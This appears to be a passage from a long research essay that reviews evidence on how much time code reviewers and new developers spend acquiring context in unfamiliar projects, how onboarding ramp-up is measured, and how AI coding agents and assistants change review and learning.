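Most of this research concerns code written by a colleague, whom the reviewer could ask for an explanation. Bacchelli and Bird found that Microsoft's reviewers went to talk to someone in person 20% to 40% of the time. The person who prompted an agent may not be able to explain its work, so both insiders and outsiders may lose an easy way to get context.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. Respondents ranked eight activities by how much time they took. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 means the most time.

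| Activity | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding context | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintenance | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running or exploring the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
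| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

When code is AI-written, reviewers put less emphasis on the stated purpose of a change and more on the code around it, probably because they don't trust the description. The share who ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify difficult logic also fell, from 71% to 50%. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context, the most common theme.

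Respondents also gave different answers about what justifies approval. For human-written code, they most often chose tests that cover the risky behaviour. For AI-written code, they most often chose the reviewer's own ability to reason through all the critical cases, which 55% picked, compared with 29% for human-written code. This standard is hard for an outsider to meet, because even a skilled engineer can only reason through the cases she thinks of. One of the shop's critical cases is a bank that responds slowly, and she wouldn't know to include it unless she knew about the double payments.

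Ranking review activities by time doesn't show how long each one takes. The top activity of eight might take 13% of a review or 90% of it, and an activity can rise in the ranking while taking less time if the whole review gets shorter. But a ranking can still limit the share of a review that some activities take. A reviewer whose ranking matches the average order for AI-written code spends the most time on logic, followed by tests, surrounding context and intent. Logic and tests each take at least as long as context or intent, so context and intent together can take at most half of the review.

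That limit is evidence against the idea that reviewers in general spend most of their time on context. It is weaker evidence about outsiders, because the survey didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar projects, and many respondents were presumably thinking of code they review regularly. Averages also hide large differences between individual respondents' orders, and reviewers learn about a project while they run its code or reason about its logic.

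*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a human reviewer started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, based on 6,519 conversations about agents' code and 116,874 about people's code. The extra length may not mean that AI-written code takes more effort to review.

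The 11.8% increase is in comments per conversation, not hours. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase means roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments have nothing to do with the reviewer's lack of context. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, the reviewer asked where it was, and the agent explained that it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer was managing the agent, and someone who had worked on the project for ten years would have had the same trouble.

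Zhong and colleagues sorted the opening comments of these review conversations by purpose. Reviewers asked for clarification about context, reasons or design in 31% of opening comments on human-written code but only 17% of those on agents' code. If reviewers were rebuilding missing context through conversation, the share should have been higher for agents' code. Perhaps agents write fuller descriptions, or reviewers see no point in asking a program for its reasons. Reviewers may also have stopped looking for the reasons, in which case they are skipping context that they would once have acquired.

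Comments can't show which explanation is right, partly because many pull requests have none from a person. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of the agent-written pull requests in a large sample had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. A maintainer may have read some of them carefully and merged them without commenting. An outsider's quick approval would leave just as little record, so a count of comments leaves out the reviews where a lack of context could do the most harm.

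### Watching reviewers at work

A better method is to record where reviewers look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker on 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled some sections as written by an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they did not read those sections more thoroughly.

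This can't be extra time spent learning a project, because there was no project to learn. Each pull request was a single new file of about 77 lines, and the researchers had removed lines that depended on other files. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, but it also removed nearly everything that separates an insider from an outsider. Even so, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check against or as background.

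Earlier eye-tracking research has mostly examined which code attracts attention. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes one such study, by Begel and Vrzakova, which identified five kinds of code element that might prompt a reviewer to comment. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues point out that studies of reviewers often use small changes from systems the participants have never seen. Such experiments have no maintainers to compare with the outsiders.

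Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 real reviews from their own queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewer began by building context, and in the other two the reviewer already had it. Reviewers consulted the title and description in 21 reviews and the issue tracker in 11. In a fifth of the sessions, they also had to look at other pull requests. The researchers recorded the order of these activities. Sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average, including an interview after each review. But these reviewers were working on their own teams' projects, so the study can't show how an outsider would have divided the time.

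Reviewers who know a project well can still find some changes to it unfamiliar. One technical lead, who checks every change to her project, moved through a review without stopping to work anything out, but she said that a completely new kind of change could take her an hour. Another reviewer, who had been on his project for ten years, said he trusts the automated tests when a pull request is "really really big". A long agent run can easily produce a change of that size, and even a maintainer may then review it much as an outsider would, by relying on signals that don't depend on knowing the code.

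### Do outsiders spend most of their time on context?

METR's scoring times come closest to testing the strong claim, that unfamiliar reviewers spend more than half of their review time on context. The average contractor's review took 8 minutes, so the claim holds if they spent less than 4 minutes examining the code. A maintainer's entire review took 3.5 minutes. If contractors examined the code at that speed, they spent 56% of their time on context. If they needed one more minute to examine it, because they were less skilled or less sure of themselves, the share falls below half, to 44%.

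One tester whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed made almost the same claim, saying that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time." This is one person's impression, and it covers more than acquiring context. It also includes working out what the changed lines do, which even a maintainer has to do.

This evidence makes the claim plausible for outsiders who keep learning until they can judge as well as a maintainer. METR's contractors apparently stopped well short of that point, and acquiring the missing context would have taken them more time. The claim is doubtful for outsiders as they usually review. The evidence that they judge less reliably is stronger than the evidence that they spend most of their hours on context, but both depend heavily on one small experiment.

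## How much of developers' time goes to understanding existing code?

Programmers often say they spend at least half their working time figuring out what existing code does. Researchers call this program comprehension, and they have measured it more thoroughly than the equivalent work in review. The best-known figure, 58%, comes from *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018), which logged the activity of 78 professional developers. Other studies put the share at 70%, or at much less than half, largely because they count different things as understanding.

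### What counts as a minute of understanding

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so every method measures a substitute. The oldest method is the diary. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) describes a study in which 13 developers recorded every hour for a year which of 13 activities they were doing. The activities were mostly project stages, such as design, coding and testing. Coding took about half of the time, but an hour of coding may consist largely of reading, so this kind of diary doesn't measure how much time goes to understanding.

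Observers can record more detail, but only for short periods. LaToza and colleagues describe another study in which researchers watched eight developers for an hour each and counted how often they switched activities. Reading source code was among the most frequent activities, but the counts don't show how much time it took. Ko and colleagues transcribed screen recordings of ten people at work and, according to Xia and colleagues, found that understanding took around 35% of the time. That result depends on the researchers' judgement of what each person was doing.

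Researchers can monitor developers for much longer with logging software. *The Work Life of Developers* (Meyer, Barton and colleagues, 2018) monitored 20 developers at four companies for an average of 11 workdays each. The software records keystrokes, mouse events and the active window, so researchers need a rule for how to count time when a developer isn't using the keyboard or mouse.

The most influential rule for measuring this time comes from *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, by Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, and Xia and colleagues adopted it with small changes. Software groups keystrokes and mouse events into bursts. A burst ends after a gap of more than one second, which is roughly the time a person takes to stop acting and start thinking. The software counts pauses between one second and five minutes as understanding and leaves out longer ones as breaks. It also counts moving the mouse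 without clicking as understanding, because people often follow the text with the pointer as they read.

Suppose a maintainer of the online shop stops typing for two minutes while she looks at the refund code. If she is working out why it waits for the bank, the rule correctly counts those minutes as understanding. But the software would record the same two minutes if she were choosing a name for a new function or reading a message on her phone. If she spends ten minutes asking a colleague about the double payments, the software records no understanding. Such conversations are common. Developers in LaToza and colleagues' research had an average of 8.4 unplanned meetings a week with teammates. The rule can therefore overestimate or underestimate the time spent understanding code, and the size of either error is unknown.

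### The 58% figure

Xia and colleagues recruited developers from seven projects, ranging from 300,000 to 11 million lines of code, at two large Chinese outsourcing companies. Of the 410 developers they invited, 83 let them install the logging software for two weeks, and they later excluded five. The data from the remaining 78 covered 3,148 hours of work. The software recorded activity in web browsers and document editors as well as code editors, and it filtered out news, shopping and game websites.

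Developers spent 57.6% of their time understanding code, with project averages between 52% and 64%. They spent another 24% navigating, such as by searching or clicking through files, and 5% editing.

Much of the comprehension had little to do with existing code. Of the 58% of their time that developers spent on comprehension, 20 percentage points were in code editors, 27 in web browsers and 10 in document editors. In a sample of 3,000 web pages that the developers visited, 43% were part of a search for a solution to a technical problem. Someone who looks up how to connect to a database learns a general skill rather than how the project works. Comprehension in code and document editors alone took about 30% of developers' time, and even that includes pauses in which they were planning new code.

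The share fell steeply with experience:

| Professional experience | Time spent on comprehension |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years | 66% |
| 3 to 5 years | 56% |
| More than 5 years | 44% |

These are years in the profession, not years on the project, so the table mixes skill with familiarity. One senior developer told the researchers that most of his 20 or so projects were so similar that he could guess the code from the requirements, but that he would still need a lot of time on an unfamiliar kind of project. When the researchers later showed him their results, he disagreed with the result in the table. He thought senior people should need more time for comprehension, because they do work such as code review.

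Comprehension also took a larger share of time on projects in maintenance (already released) than on projects still in development. The paper reports 63.22% and 53.54%, but it prints the same two numbers for Java and C# projects, although these groups contain different projects, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. The difference between phases still seems real, because weighting each project's average by its number of participants gives about 63% for maintenance and 54% for development. Interviewees attributed the difference to larger codebases and staff turnover. One said that half of his team sometimes leaves, and the newcomers then have to learn the code.

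The 58% estimate for comprehension depends partly on the one-second threshold. It rises to 61% with a threshold of half a second and falls to 53% with a second and a half. The five-minute limit could matter more, since one four-minute pause adds as much time as 120 two-second pauses. Xia and colleagues asked two developers to watch recordings of their own work and label what they had been doing. Their labels matched the software's almost perfectly, but the developers were labelling bursts of activity, so the check is weak evidence about the pauses between bursts.

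The logs are also poor at showing why a developer was slow, because a recording shows a missing comment but usually not a gap in someone's knowledge. The researchers examined 200 sessions with more than 20 minutes of comprehension and blamed missing or thin comments in 46% of them and missing or unclear documents in 40%. In one case, a developer spent over two hours on a requirement that explained too briefly how to transfer a fund. The researchers didn't attribute any session to unfamiliarity with the business rules, although five of the ten developers they interviewed named this as a cause.

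### Why other studies get 70%, or much less

Minelli and colleagues logged 197 hours of work by 18 developers (Xia and colleagues mistakenly give 700 hours) in Pharo, a code editor for the programming language Smalltalk. Their headline figure was that developers spent 70% of their time understanding code.

| Activity | Xia and colleagues | Minelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 57.6% | 69.9% |
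| Navigation | 24.0% | 3.6% |
| Editing | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Arranging windows | no separate category | 13.8% |
| Outside the code editor | divided among the other rows | 7.9% |
| Other | 13.4% | – |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies separate comprehension from navigation. Xia and colleagues point out that readers who regard navigation as part of comprehension can add the two. Their study then has the higher total, at 82%, compared with 73% for Minelli and colleagues, whose figure for comprehension alone was higher. The studies also cover different work. Minelli and colleagues put all time outside Pharo in a separate category, so reading a web page about an error never counted as understanding.

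The 70% depends even more heavily on the rule about pauses, which account for 65.5 of the 69.9 percentage points. The study found that people in a code editor spend about two-thirds of their time with their hands still. That finding is useful, but it is an assumption that all of this time goes to understanding code.

The hours were also unevenly distributed, with one doctoral student supplying 45% of them and three doctoral students together supplying 86%. These three spent 75%, 53% and 75% of their time understanding code, so the average would have been lower if the student at 53% had recorded the most hours.

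LaToza and colleagues surveyed 104 software engineers at Microsoft, who estimated how they had divided the past week among nine activities, including designing, writing new code, editing existing code, communicating and understanding. Understanding meant finding out what code does, why it does it, or why somebody designed it that way. The median shares of the nine activities were similar, so a typical engineer can't have spent close to half the week on understanding.

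LaToza and colleagues expected errors in the estimates because memory is unreliable, but the large difference probably comes mainly from how time is classified. Engineers answering the survey classify time by its purpose, while logging software classifies it by what their hands are doing. An engineer who stops for a minute while changing a function will remember the whole episode as editing, but the software counts that minute as understanding. The survey's numbers are rougher, but its definition better suits a company that wants to know how long its staff spend learning about code before they can start work.

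### Where "half of the time" comes from

The claim that developers spend half their time understanding code is much older than these logs. *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, a page from the makers of the programming tool Glamorous Toolkit, traces it to a 1979 textbook by Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon and notes that the book doesn't explain how they got their figure. The 67% that the page quotes is the share of development time spent on maintenance (repairing and extending existing software), not on understanding code. Minelli and colleagues cite the same book for a different estimate, that comprehension takes more than half of maintenance time.

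Fjeldstad and Hamlen gave more specific numbers in a report that later papers date to 1982 or 1983. According to Rugaber's *Program Comprehension* (1995), they found that comprehension took 47% of the time spent on enhancements and 62% of the time spent on corrections. They counted reading documentation, scanning source code and understanding the changes to be made as comprehension. *Program Understanding*, an entry in a wiki for researchers, cites Corbi (1989), another common source, for the claim that understanding code takes up to 50% of maintenance effort.

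All of these estimates are about maintenance, and Corbi's is a maximum, but people who repeat them often leave out both qualifications. In *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data*, Minelli, Mocci and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance accounts for 55% to 95% of a system's total cost. If comprehension takes half of that, it accounts for 28% to 48% of the total.

Xia and colleagues and Minelli and colleagues both describe the early evidence as anecdotal, which seems fair. The estimate that developers spend half their time understanding code may still be about right. Xia and colleagues' logs support it better than any of the original sources do, provided that comprehension includes web searches and pauses for thought.

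### Logging a developer who uses an agent

Xia and colleagues collected their data around 2016, long before agents could write much of a project's code. Editing took so little time that if an agent had done all of it and nothing else had changed, the share of time spent on comprehension would have risen only from 58% to 61%. In practice, an agent also takes over much of the thinking that developers used to do between bursts of typing. The logs counted that thinking as comprehension, so comprehension's share could just as easily fall.

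The old rules would also misclassify time spent working with an agent. They would count a four-minute wait for an agent to finish as understanding, but drop a six-minute wait from the data. Xia and colleagues' software labels ordinary typing as editing, so it would count typing a long instruction to an agent as writing code. It also ignores command-line tools, where a developer may do most of the work with an agent. A fair comparison with 2016 would have to separate waiting, writing instructions and reading the agent's code. Otherwise the measured share of time spent on understanding could change a great deal even if developers understood as much as before.

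### From writing code to reviewing it

The volunteers in Minelli and colleagues' Pharo study were working on their own projects, yet the three main contributors spent 53% to 75% of their time on what the researchers counted as understanding. The developers Xia and colleagues studied were mostly doing their regular jobs. Even allowing for generous counting, familiarity with code doesn't remove the need to read and think about it. A maintainer who reviews an agent's pull request will also have a lot to understand.

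The 58% doesn't measure the share of a review that goes to acquiring context. Reviewers mostly read, so if Xia and colleagues had logged someone reviewing the partial refunds, their software would have counted nearly everything except navigation and typing comments as comprehension, whether the reviewer was the maintainer or an outsider. The software can't separate acquiring context from examining the work, and the strong claim about outsiders depends on that distinction.

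A comparison between people who know a project and people who don't would be more relevant. Minelli and colleagues' earlier study comes fairly close. It logged seven developers doing their ordinary work in Smalltalk and 15 master's students extending a Java system that none of them had seen before. The recordings didn't show when editing began, so the researchers had to assume how much of each interval was spent editing. Under their middle assumption, understanding code took 75% of the students' time and 71% of the developers'. Their extreme assumptions give figures from 54% to 94%.

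Even the four-point gap may come from differences in the tracking software. The researchers counted developers' inspection of a running program as a separate activity, which took 7% of their time. The software that tracked the students couldn't detect inspection, so any time they spent on it was counted as understanding. Adding inspection to understanding raises the developers' share to 78%, slightly above the students'. In sessions where developers were extending software, as the students were, the combined share is 75%, equal to the students'.

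The students may still have lost time by being new to the system, because percentages are a poor way to detect such a loss. For example, if a maintainer spends six hours of a ten-hour job on comprehension, and an outsider needs the same ten hours plus 80 minutes to learn the project (the average gap in METR's small experiment), comprehension takes 60% of the maintainer's time and 65% of the outsider's. That difference is far smaller than the differences between individuals or the effect of changing the rule for pauses. The lost time would be easier to see in hours, but the students and the developers had different tasks, so their hours aren't comparable.

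LaToza and colleagues' survey provides better evidence that familiarity matters, although it concerns difficulty rather than time. Of the engineers surveyed, 56% said that understanding code someone else wrote was a serious problem, but only 17% said the same about code they had written themselves a while ago. They had spent an average of 2.9 years on their current teams, so many of them were presumably thinking of code by colleagues who worked nearby.

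Xia and colleagues logged one person who was new to a project. He worked 96 hours in two weeks, compared with a median of 37 for all the volunteers, and told the researchers he was working long days to become familiar with the project. They removed his data as noise, which was reasonable in a study of ordinary working weeks but excluded the participant whose situation was most like an outsider's.

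## How long does it take to get to know an unfamiliar project?

Xia and colleagues left out the hours of a newcomer who was going through what software companies call ramp-up. Ramp-up time is how long a newcomer takes to reach a stated level of output on a project, so it depends heavily on the level chosen. A new hire may deliver a first change within days, match colleagues' monthly output within a few months and still be improving at hard tasks three years later.

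### What newcomers learn first

*The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (Sim and Holt, 1998) compares joining a software team to moving abroad for a job, where the immigrant has to learn the work, the local customs and sometimes a new language. Sim and Holt interviewed only four of these "software immigrants", but the comparison has lasted. *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues) describes 18 newcomers to 18 projects as people getting used to unfamiliar terrain. According to *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024), much of what newcomers need to know already exists, but they have to gather it from many sources.

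Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had just joined a team and 15 managers who had recently taken someone on. The newcomers had to learn the code, the tools, the business and its customers, and who was responsible for what. They learned much of this by doing ordinary work, and 41 of the 61 tasks they described taught them something. Two managers gave a rough timetable:

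| Stage | One manager's plan | Another manager's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Simple bugs or settings, to learn the development process | Learn the tools and source code |
| Next few weeks | Small bugs and features, to get oriented in the code | Learn the customer's point of view |
| After some months | Become an expert in one area (months 3 to 9) | Design or add something thoughtfully (months 3 to 4) |
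| Later | Handle the design of a new feature | Work independently (month 6) |

Both managers' timetables are expectations, not measurements. They put tools and small changes first and design months later. A new programmer at the online shop would probably learn to run the tests in her first week and notice within a month that the code stores money in whole cents. Neither timetable includes a stage for explaining why the refund code waits for the bank, so she would find that out when she happened to ask or when something broke.

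Fourteen of the 32 developers moved from simple tasks to complex ones, twelve took whatever was most urgent, and six started with loosely defined problems. One of the twelve had to learn the system piece by piece as he worked. Someone who reviews whichever pull request comes next is in much the same position.

### Why output levels off before knowledge does

*Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) measured how developers' output changed as they spent longer on a project. In three small and medium projects, the number of tasks a developer completed per month levelled off within a few months. In a large project, this took up to 12 months. Judged by task counts alone, developers gain little from more familiarity after a year.

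When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity kept rising for the whole three years they measured. Both results can be true if developers take on harder work as they learn. Suppose a programmer at the shop completes eight tasks a month, both half a year after she starts and three years after. If the early tasks were corrections to receipts and the later ones were changes to the refund logic, she can do far more than she could at first. Zhou and Mockus also found that developers' tasks became steadily more central to the project, for example by mattering more to customers or to the system as a whole.

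Programmers therefore need months to know a project well enough to do ordinary tasks at a normal pace, and years for the tasks that affect everything else. Some of the three-year rise probably has other causes, since programmers also gain general skill, managers come to trust them with harder tasks, and those who struggle may leave early.

Deep familiarity may take so long because much of it concerns rare events. Suppose people learn about a hazard only when it comes up, and it comes up at random, once every T months on average. The chance that someone has encountered it after t months is then 1 − e^(−t/T).

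| Time on the project | Chance of having met a monthly problem | Chance of having met a two-yearly problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63% | 4% |
| 6 months | over 99% | 22% |
| 1 year | over 99% | 39% |
| 3 years | over 99% | 78% |

After six months, the shop's new programmer has seen nearly every problem that comes up monthly, so her output looks normal. But if the bank slows down badly only once every two years, the chance that she has seen it happen is about one in five. The model underestimates what she knows, because colleagues tell stories and good teams write up their incidents. Still, a reviewer who knows only the monthly problems would approve the agent's removal of the wait.

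### First check-ins and full output at Microsoft

In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues measured how quickly new hires became productive in eight large Microsoft product groups. They recorded how long each person took to make a first check-in, meaning the first change to reach the product's main code, and how long they took to match the median existing employee in check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

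To keep the actual times confidential, the researchers gave durations only as percentages of the longest ramp-up time, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many weeks either milestone took. New hires matched their colleagues in check-ins after 32% to 45% of that time, in lines changed after 45% to 81%, and in files changed after 68% to 100%. If the longest time was a year, which is only a guess, they needed about four to five and a half months for check-ins and eight to twelve for files.

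The researchers suggest that new hires take longest to ramp up in the number of files they change because changing many files requires a broader understanding. This measure is therefore the most relevant one for somebody reviewing a change to 30 files. The choice of measure matters a lot, since the same new hires appear to ramp up about twice as fast if a manager counts check-ins instead.

Other accounts of onboarding at Microsoft are vague or inconsistent about how long it takes. In a follow-up with the same main title, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) say new hires "often take several weeks" to match existing employees. Ju and colleagues cite earlier research in which onboarding could take over six months, even for people moving within a company. The two estimates may differ because they assume different levels of output.

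A quick first check-in did little to predict how soon a new hire would be fully productive. Across the eight groups and three measures, the correlation between the time to first check-in and the ramp-up time that followed ranged from −0.52 to +0.13, and most values were slightly negative. The correlation can be negative because a later check-in leaves less of the ramp-up still to come. If two people each need 40 weeks, one who checks in during week 2 has 38 weeks left, while one who waits until week 10 has 30.

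Managers may still be able to help by bringing the first contribution forward. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a trivial first pull request, such as fixing a typo. Time to the first pull request fell by 30%, and these new hires submitted 23% more pull requests over their first year than a control group. Houck and colleagues give few details of the method, but they credit the gain to new hires having to set up their computers, find their way around the code and learn how the team reviews changes.

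Among the new hires Rastogi and colleagues studied, those at mid and senior levels took about 20% longer than beginners to make a first check-in, and about 22% longer to match their colleagues in number of files changed. General skill evidently doesn't replace familiarity with a project, though task assignment may explain part of the difference. In Ju and colleagues' survey, 28% of managers said they start senior newcomers on loosely defined problems, compared with 6% for juniors, and such problems take longer to turn into code.

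Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed new hires about what had helped or hindered them, and received 411 complete responses. Of the 405 respondents who answered about missing documentation, 267 said it lengthened the time to a first check-in. In most product groups, new hires also blamed slow permissions, old code and dependence on other people's work. They said that having mentors, asking questions and already knowing the languages and tools shortened ramp-up. Some of the delays, such as slow permissions, come from a lack of access rather than understanding.

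New hires also said that preparatory tasks, which included code review, delayed their first check-in. If a company counts only check-ins, the hours a newcomer spends reviewing code look like lost time, even if she learned how the system fits together by doing it.

The study counted people who transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft as existing employees, so it can't show how long an experienced colleague takes to learn a different project. Companies that borrow a reviewer from another team would want to know that.

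### Faster pull requests with AI

The most striking recent figures come from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reported in September 2025 on new hires at six multinational companies:

| Use of AI | Days to tenth pull request |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| Monthly | 84 |
| Weekly | 73.5 |
| Daily | 49 |

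DX has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells to companies that want to measure and speed up their developers. It also didn't assign people to use AI at random, so daily users may have been keener, or on teams whose work splits easily into small changes. Causation may also run the other way, since a new hire still waiting for permissions has little reason to use a coding tool every day.

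DX's own data give another reason to doubt that the gap in its table shows daily users learning the project faster. After onboarding, daily users went on shipping 1.3 changes a week, compared with 0.65 for non-users. At those rates, ten changes would take 54 days and 108 days respectively, even with no learning period. The gap is about what one would expect if daily users submit code twice as often at every stage of the job.

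Field experiments suggest a smaller effect on output. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) summarises experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. A gain of that size would cut 91 days to about 72, not 49. Newer tools may have larger effects, so this doesn't prove that the rest of DX's gap comes from differences between the people.

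In DX's update *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, Reock (2026) reports an average of 33 days to the tenth merged pull request, down from 39 in late 2025. The data cover developers who used AI daily at 400 randomly chosen companies. Random selection makes the sample more representative, but it doesn't show how long the same developers would have taken without AI. The 33-day average also can't be added to the earlier table to show a trend, because that table covers six different companies. Reock says the measure doesn't show the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how deeply new hires understand their systems.

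DX defends using the tenth pull request as its milestone by citing Houck's claim that it gives a better than even chance of predicting a developer's coding output for the next two years. Predicting output may not show how well a developer understands the system, since people who submit code often at the start may well keep doing so whether or not they understand much of it.

AI probably shortens the earliest stage of onboarding. Houck and colleagues report that FirstMate, an onboarding tool at Microsoft, automated computer setup, the search for documents and a first tour of the code, which cut the time to the first pull request by 65%. Participants in *Echoes of AI* (2025) also said that AI made it easier to get started with unfamiliar technology. But a person can finish setup quickly without learning anything about the project's past decisions.

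### When researchers test understanding directly

Pull requests are a reasonable sign that a newcomer understands the project only if writing them required that understanding. Before AI, someone who added partial refunds to a shop's software had to read the refund code first. Now an agent can read the code and write the change.

Few studies test whether understanding keeps up with output. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies explicitly about productivity measure it mainly by output, time and the code produced. The studies that do test understanding are small but independent of companies that sell measurement.

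In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application, the first without GitHub's Copilot assistant and the second with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part in 11 minutes rather than 21, and their code passed 7.2 of 13 tests rather than 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the codebase with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

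Everyone used Copilot second, after working in the same code for up to half an hour, so if anything their scores should have gone up. The study shows that output can rise by 70% while a newcomer's measured understanding stays about the same, though fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored poorly on the questions.

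In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly assigned 54 students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code than the chatbot's users, who wrote the code themselves. The agent's users could inspect every edit before accepting it and read summaries of what the agent had done, which resembles a reviewer's job. However, the students were building something new rather than joining an existing project, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model far behind current ones.

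Evidence about learning a tool is also relevant, though learning a project is different. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI assistance. The AI group scored 17% lower on a later quiz and was not significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The trial came from Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

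A trial by Contractor and Reyes, described in the same survey of the evidence, had the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, mostly for those who had asked it to explain concepts. So two new hires could reach their tenth pull request on the same day but have learned very different amounts. One who asks why the refund code waits may learn faster than any earlier newcomer, while one who asks only for working code may learn almost nothing.

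### How much of this applies to reviewers

A reviewer often needs less context than a new author does. She is judging one change, so she doesn't have to learn how to release software or become productive in every part of the system. METR's contractors took about 80 minutes longer than maintainers to fix small issues, rather than several months longer, because each needed to understand only a small part of the repository.

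Larger changes take longer, even for people who have help. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, gave ten student developers three hours to repair user registration in an unfamiliar 35,000-line system. The repair involved five files. Three of the five students with ChatGPT finished, but only one of the five without it. They had to write the change as well as understand it, so a reviewer might need less time. But many agent-written pull requests affect more than five files.

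Reviewing is harder than writing in other ways. An author can start from a known file and find mistakes from failing tests, while a reviewer has to notice what is missing, such as a change to the shop's nightly program. Managers also give new authors easy tasks. An agent's pull request is as large as the task required, so a reviewer in her second month may have to judge a change that her manager wouldn't ask her to write until her second year. For a change like the partial refunds, the three-year curve is probably a better guide to the familiarity she needs than the one that flattens within months.

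No comparable curve exists for reviewers. The closest evidence is from Bosu and colleagues, who found that the proportion of useful review comments at Microsoft levelled off after a reviewer's first year at the company. This resembles Zhou and Mockus's unadjusted task count and may level off for the same reason. The measure gives a useful comment about a variable name the same weight as one that stops the shop from paying its customers twice. If researchers weighted comments by the harm they prevented, they might find that reviewers keep improving for years.

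## Does the cost grow with the codebase or with the change?

Zhou and Mockus found that developers take longer to reach their normal output in a large project than in a small one. But a reviewer judges only one change, so this doesn't show that reviews take more effort in large repositories. Whether the effort depends on the codebase or on the change matters because a manager can ask an agent for smaller changes but can't easily shrink the company's codebase.

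### Entry cost, repository size and footprint

Reviewers may need a fixed amount of time to acquire context when they start on a project. A reviewer who is new to the online shop learns how to run its tests, that it stores money in whole cents, and whom to ask about tax. After that, she needs little extra context to review even large changes. METR's contractors fit this pattern fairly well, since they lost about the same amount of time on each issue.

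Acquiring context may instead take more work in a larger repository, which has more functions that an agent should have reused, more local conventions and more places where a change could cause problems.

The effort of acquiring context may also rise with the change's footprint. In that case, a reviewer needs to understand only the part of the project that the change can affect, whether the repository has 500 files or 50,000.

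These hypotheses can all be partly true. If R is the number of code files in the repository and F is the number of files in the footprint, a simple formula for context time is C = a + bR + cF. The entry cost is a, and b and c are the extra minutes for each additional file in the repository and in the footprint, respectively. The hypotheses differ in which term is largest for real changes.

Suppose the shop's repository has grown to 20,000 code files. The function that divides amounts without losing a cent is used in 400 places. It splits $10 three ways into $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. An agent edits one line to put the extra cent on the last item instead of the first. Another agent adds a 500-line module that draws a chart of monthly sales, and nothing else in the repository depends on it.

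| Hypothesis | Which change needs more context? |
|---|---|
| Fixed entry cost | Neither |
| Repository size | Neither, but both need more than they would in a small repository |
| Footprint | The one-line edit, by a wide margin |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much work the review takes here. A reviewer can check the chart mostly by reading the 500 lines. She can read the one-line edit in seconds, but she also has to find out what the 400 callers do with the result. Most may just add the parts together again, in which case the position of the extra cent doesn't matter. But one might compare each part with a list from the bank that puts the extra cent on the first item.

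A reviewer facing a footprint of 400 callers may not have to learn about each one separately, because she can treat similar callers as a group. The number of different ways in which callers rely on the function probably matters more than the number of callers, but she can't know in advance how many ways there are. If 40 callers depend on the order of the parts and she reads 20 at random, she has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only the comparison with the bank depends on it, her chance is 5%. A large footprint can therefore take hours to review thoroughly, and a reviewer who hurries can miss a dependency.

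### Reading only what a task needs

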